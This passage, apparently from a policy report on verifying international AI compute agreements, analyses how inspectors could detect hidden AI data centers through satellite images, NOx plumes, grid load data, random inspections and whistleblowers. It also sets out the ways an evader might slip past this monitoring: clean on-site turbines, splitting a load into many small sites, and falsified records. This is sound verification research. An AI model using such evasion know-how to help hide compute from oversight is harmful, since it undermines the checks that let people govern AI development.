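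Recognizing a data center in a picture is also easier than knowing which pictures to examine. Epoch AI found Amazon's sites in Madison County, Mississippi, after the New York Times reported on them, and came across Amazon and Microsoft sites near Columbus, Ohio, while looking for one of Meta's. By December 3, 2026, its database covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. That is well above the 15% of chips covered by the figures Koopmanschap and Barten used. But by the central estimate, the database still misses more than half of the capacity, even though most owners of data centers aren't hiding them. Epoch AI says many of the missing sites may be smaller than 100 MW.

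The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images better for tracking construction than for finding data centers from scratch or monitoring them once they run. At Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, a developer announced in April 2025 that the steel structures of its new data center were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations. Data centers usually take 18 to 30 months from concept to operation. Inspectors could use images from that period to identify a site before it draws any power, whereas demand statistics could reveal it only afterward.

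### Sites with their own power plants

An undeclared power plant on site could keep a cluster out of the grid records and the national balance, but the plant would create other evidence. At 40% efficiency, gas turbines supplying 500 MW would burn about 2.8 million cubic meters of gas a day. The site would need a large pipeline and would release a lot of exhaust and heat.

Satellite measurements have already detected exhaust from gas turbines that power an AI data center. The turbines are in Southaven, Mississippi, about 1.5 km from the data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis. In *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026) used a NASA satellite instrument that measures air pollution over the United States every hour. They rotated each image so that the wind always blew in the same direction, then averaged the images over two weeks at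 a time, which made the faint plume stand out from the background noise. They first detected the plant in December 2025, when it was emitting 530 kg of nitrogen oxides an hour. From March to August 2026, it averaged 870 kg an hour.

Most of the turbines were temporary units without equipment to clean the exhaust. The plant's permit was for 41 cleaner turbines, which would have released about 47 kg an hour. Gauld and colleagues say their method could not have detected that amount. So the result shows that satellites can find a large, dirty plant, but not a clean one of similar size.

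Smaller plants are also harder to detect. Gauld and colleagues estimate that the turbines without cleaning equipment released 0.93 grams for each kilowatt-hour they could have generated at full output. At that rate, a 500 MW plant would release about 465 kg an hour, a little over twice the typical random error of a two-week measurement (213 kg an hour). Five separate 100 MW plants would each release about 93 kg an hour, less than half that error. The researchers also knew where to look and had images of the area from before the turbines arrived. An inspector searching a whole country would not know where to look at first, but once a suspect site turned up, archived images could show what was there before.

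According to Epoch AI, data centers that start on their own generators almost always connect to the grid eventually, and the grid operator's records would then include them.

### More sites, more chances of discovery

Splitting a load across regions can weaken a statistical search only down to the limit that the national total sets. It also has a cost that electricity figures don't measure. Each additional site needs a building, a power supply, equipment deliveries and staff, and an inspector may learn of it through any of them. If every site has the same chance p of discovery in a year, and the sites are independent, the chance that an inspector finds at least one of n sites is

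1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Nobody has published a reliable value for p, so the 5% used here is only an illustration. With five sites, the chance that all escape detection is 0.95⁵, or 77%, so the chance of finding at least one is 23%. That chance rises to 64% with 20 sites and 92% with 50.

This calculation uses the same p for a 10 MW site as for a 100 MW one, although the smaller site is probably harder to find. The next table keeps p at 5% for a 100 MW site and lowers it for smaller ones.

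| Sites sharing 500 MW | Same p for every site | p falls with the square root of size | p falls in proportion to size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 23% | 23% |
| 20 | 64% | 40% | 22% |
| 50 | 92% | 55% | 22% |

Each split of the cluster raises the chance of discovery if p falls more slowly than size, but makes almost no difference if p falls in proportion to size. A slower fall seems more realistic for exposure through people, because some jobs need as many people at a small site as at a large one. For example, keeping one guard on duty at all times takes about five people, so two such posts at each site would need 50 people for five sites and 500 for 50 sites. If each person had a 0.1% chance of revealing the project in a year, the risk from guards alone would rise from 5% to 39%. For exposure to satellites, p may fall faster than size, since Clymer's classifier went from finding everything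 to finding nothing as size fell.

A very large number of sites can make detection likely even if p is tiny. A 10²⁶ FLOP run in Rahman's simulation needed 4,706 small sites. If p were 0.1%, the chance of finding at least one would be 99%, and if p were 0.01%, it would be 38%. MIRI concludes that an evader would be highly unlikely to keep such an operation secret. That is plausible, but MIRI is defending its own draft agreement, and the conclusion depends on p not being extremely small.

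Inspectors can control part of p through random visits. Suppose 1,000 industrial sites could plausibly contain a cluster and inspectors visit 20 each year. They would have a 10% chance each year of reaching at least one of five hidden sites and a 65% chance of reaching at least one of 50. If electricity records and images narrowed the list to 200 candidates without excluding any hidden sites, the chance for five sites would rise to 41%.

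### Why the sites are not independent

The same government protects all the sites, and the same contractors may have built them, so the quality of security affects how easy every site is to find. If p is equally likely to be 1% or 9% for the whole project, its average is still 5%, but the chance of finding at least one of 20 sites is about 52% (the average of 18% and 85%), compared with 64% for independent sites. The formula therefore tends to overstate the chance of a first discovery.

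One discovery can expose several sites. A single engineer or supplier may know about many of them, and inspectors who enter one site may find contracts, shipping records and network equipment that lead to others. Sites that train a model together need data links, so finding one end of a link can help locate the other.

Power readings from the first site could also help. Comparing each of 1,000 substations with one known site is much easier than searching them all for an unknown shared pattern. Even if an hour of one-second readings is equivalent to only 360 independent ones, chance correlations would have a standard deviation of about 0.05, so a correlation of 0.8 with the known site would be unmistakable. This would work only if the sites synchronized their training, and the inspectors would need the grid operator's data.

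Baker and colleagues include whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and national intelligence in their six layers of verification. Whistleblowing and interviews have precedents and don't need new technology, but it is uncertain how well they work, because that depends on how many people take part in the violation and how loyal they are. Tips helped investigators find illegal cryptocurrency farms.

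### Which methods need the host state's consent?

Most methods that could reveal a 10 MW site need the cooperation of the state being inspected. Koopmanschap and Barten note that satellites need no cooperation, while aircraft need access to the country's airspace.

| Method | What inspectors need | Does the host state have to agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Substation balances and customer load profiles | The grid operator's and utilities' records | Yes, unless someone leaks or steals them |
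| Search for loads that move together | One-second readings from many substations | Yes, with the same exception |
| Meter at a facility | Access to the power supply of a known site | Yes |
| Probe on a chip | Access to the servers | Yes |
| Random inspections and staff interviews | Entry to sites and access to people | Yes |
| Aerial photographs | Use of the country's airspace | Yes, for open flights |
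| Satellite images and pollution measurements | Images and analysts | No |
| Whistleblowers and intelligence | Sources willing to talk, or intercepted information | No, though the state can punish sources |

Records handed over under an agreement could still be false. The agreement could let inspectors install their own meters at randomly chosen substations and compare the readings with the operator's. Officials trying to hide a 50 MW load would then have to falsify both the substation's readings and its customers' accounts without knowing which substations the inspectors would choose.

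A state's refusal to cooperate can also be informative. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat refusal itself as a violation, and point out that nuclear inspectors may already presume the worst when a state won't cooperate. But a government may have other reasons to keep foreigners out of a building, such as military work or trade secrets. A meter on the power line outside would reveal less about those than a visit, so a state complying with an AI agreement might accept the meter even where it would refuse entry.
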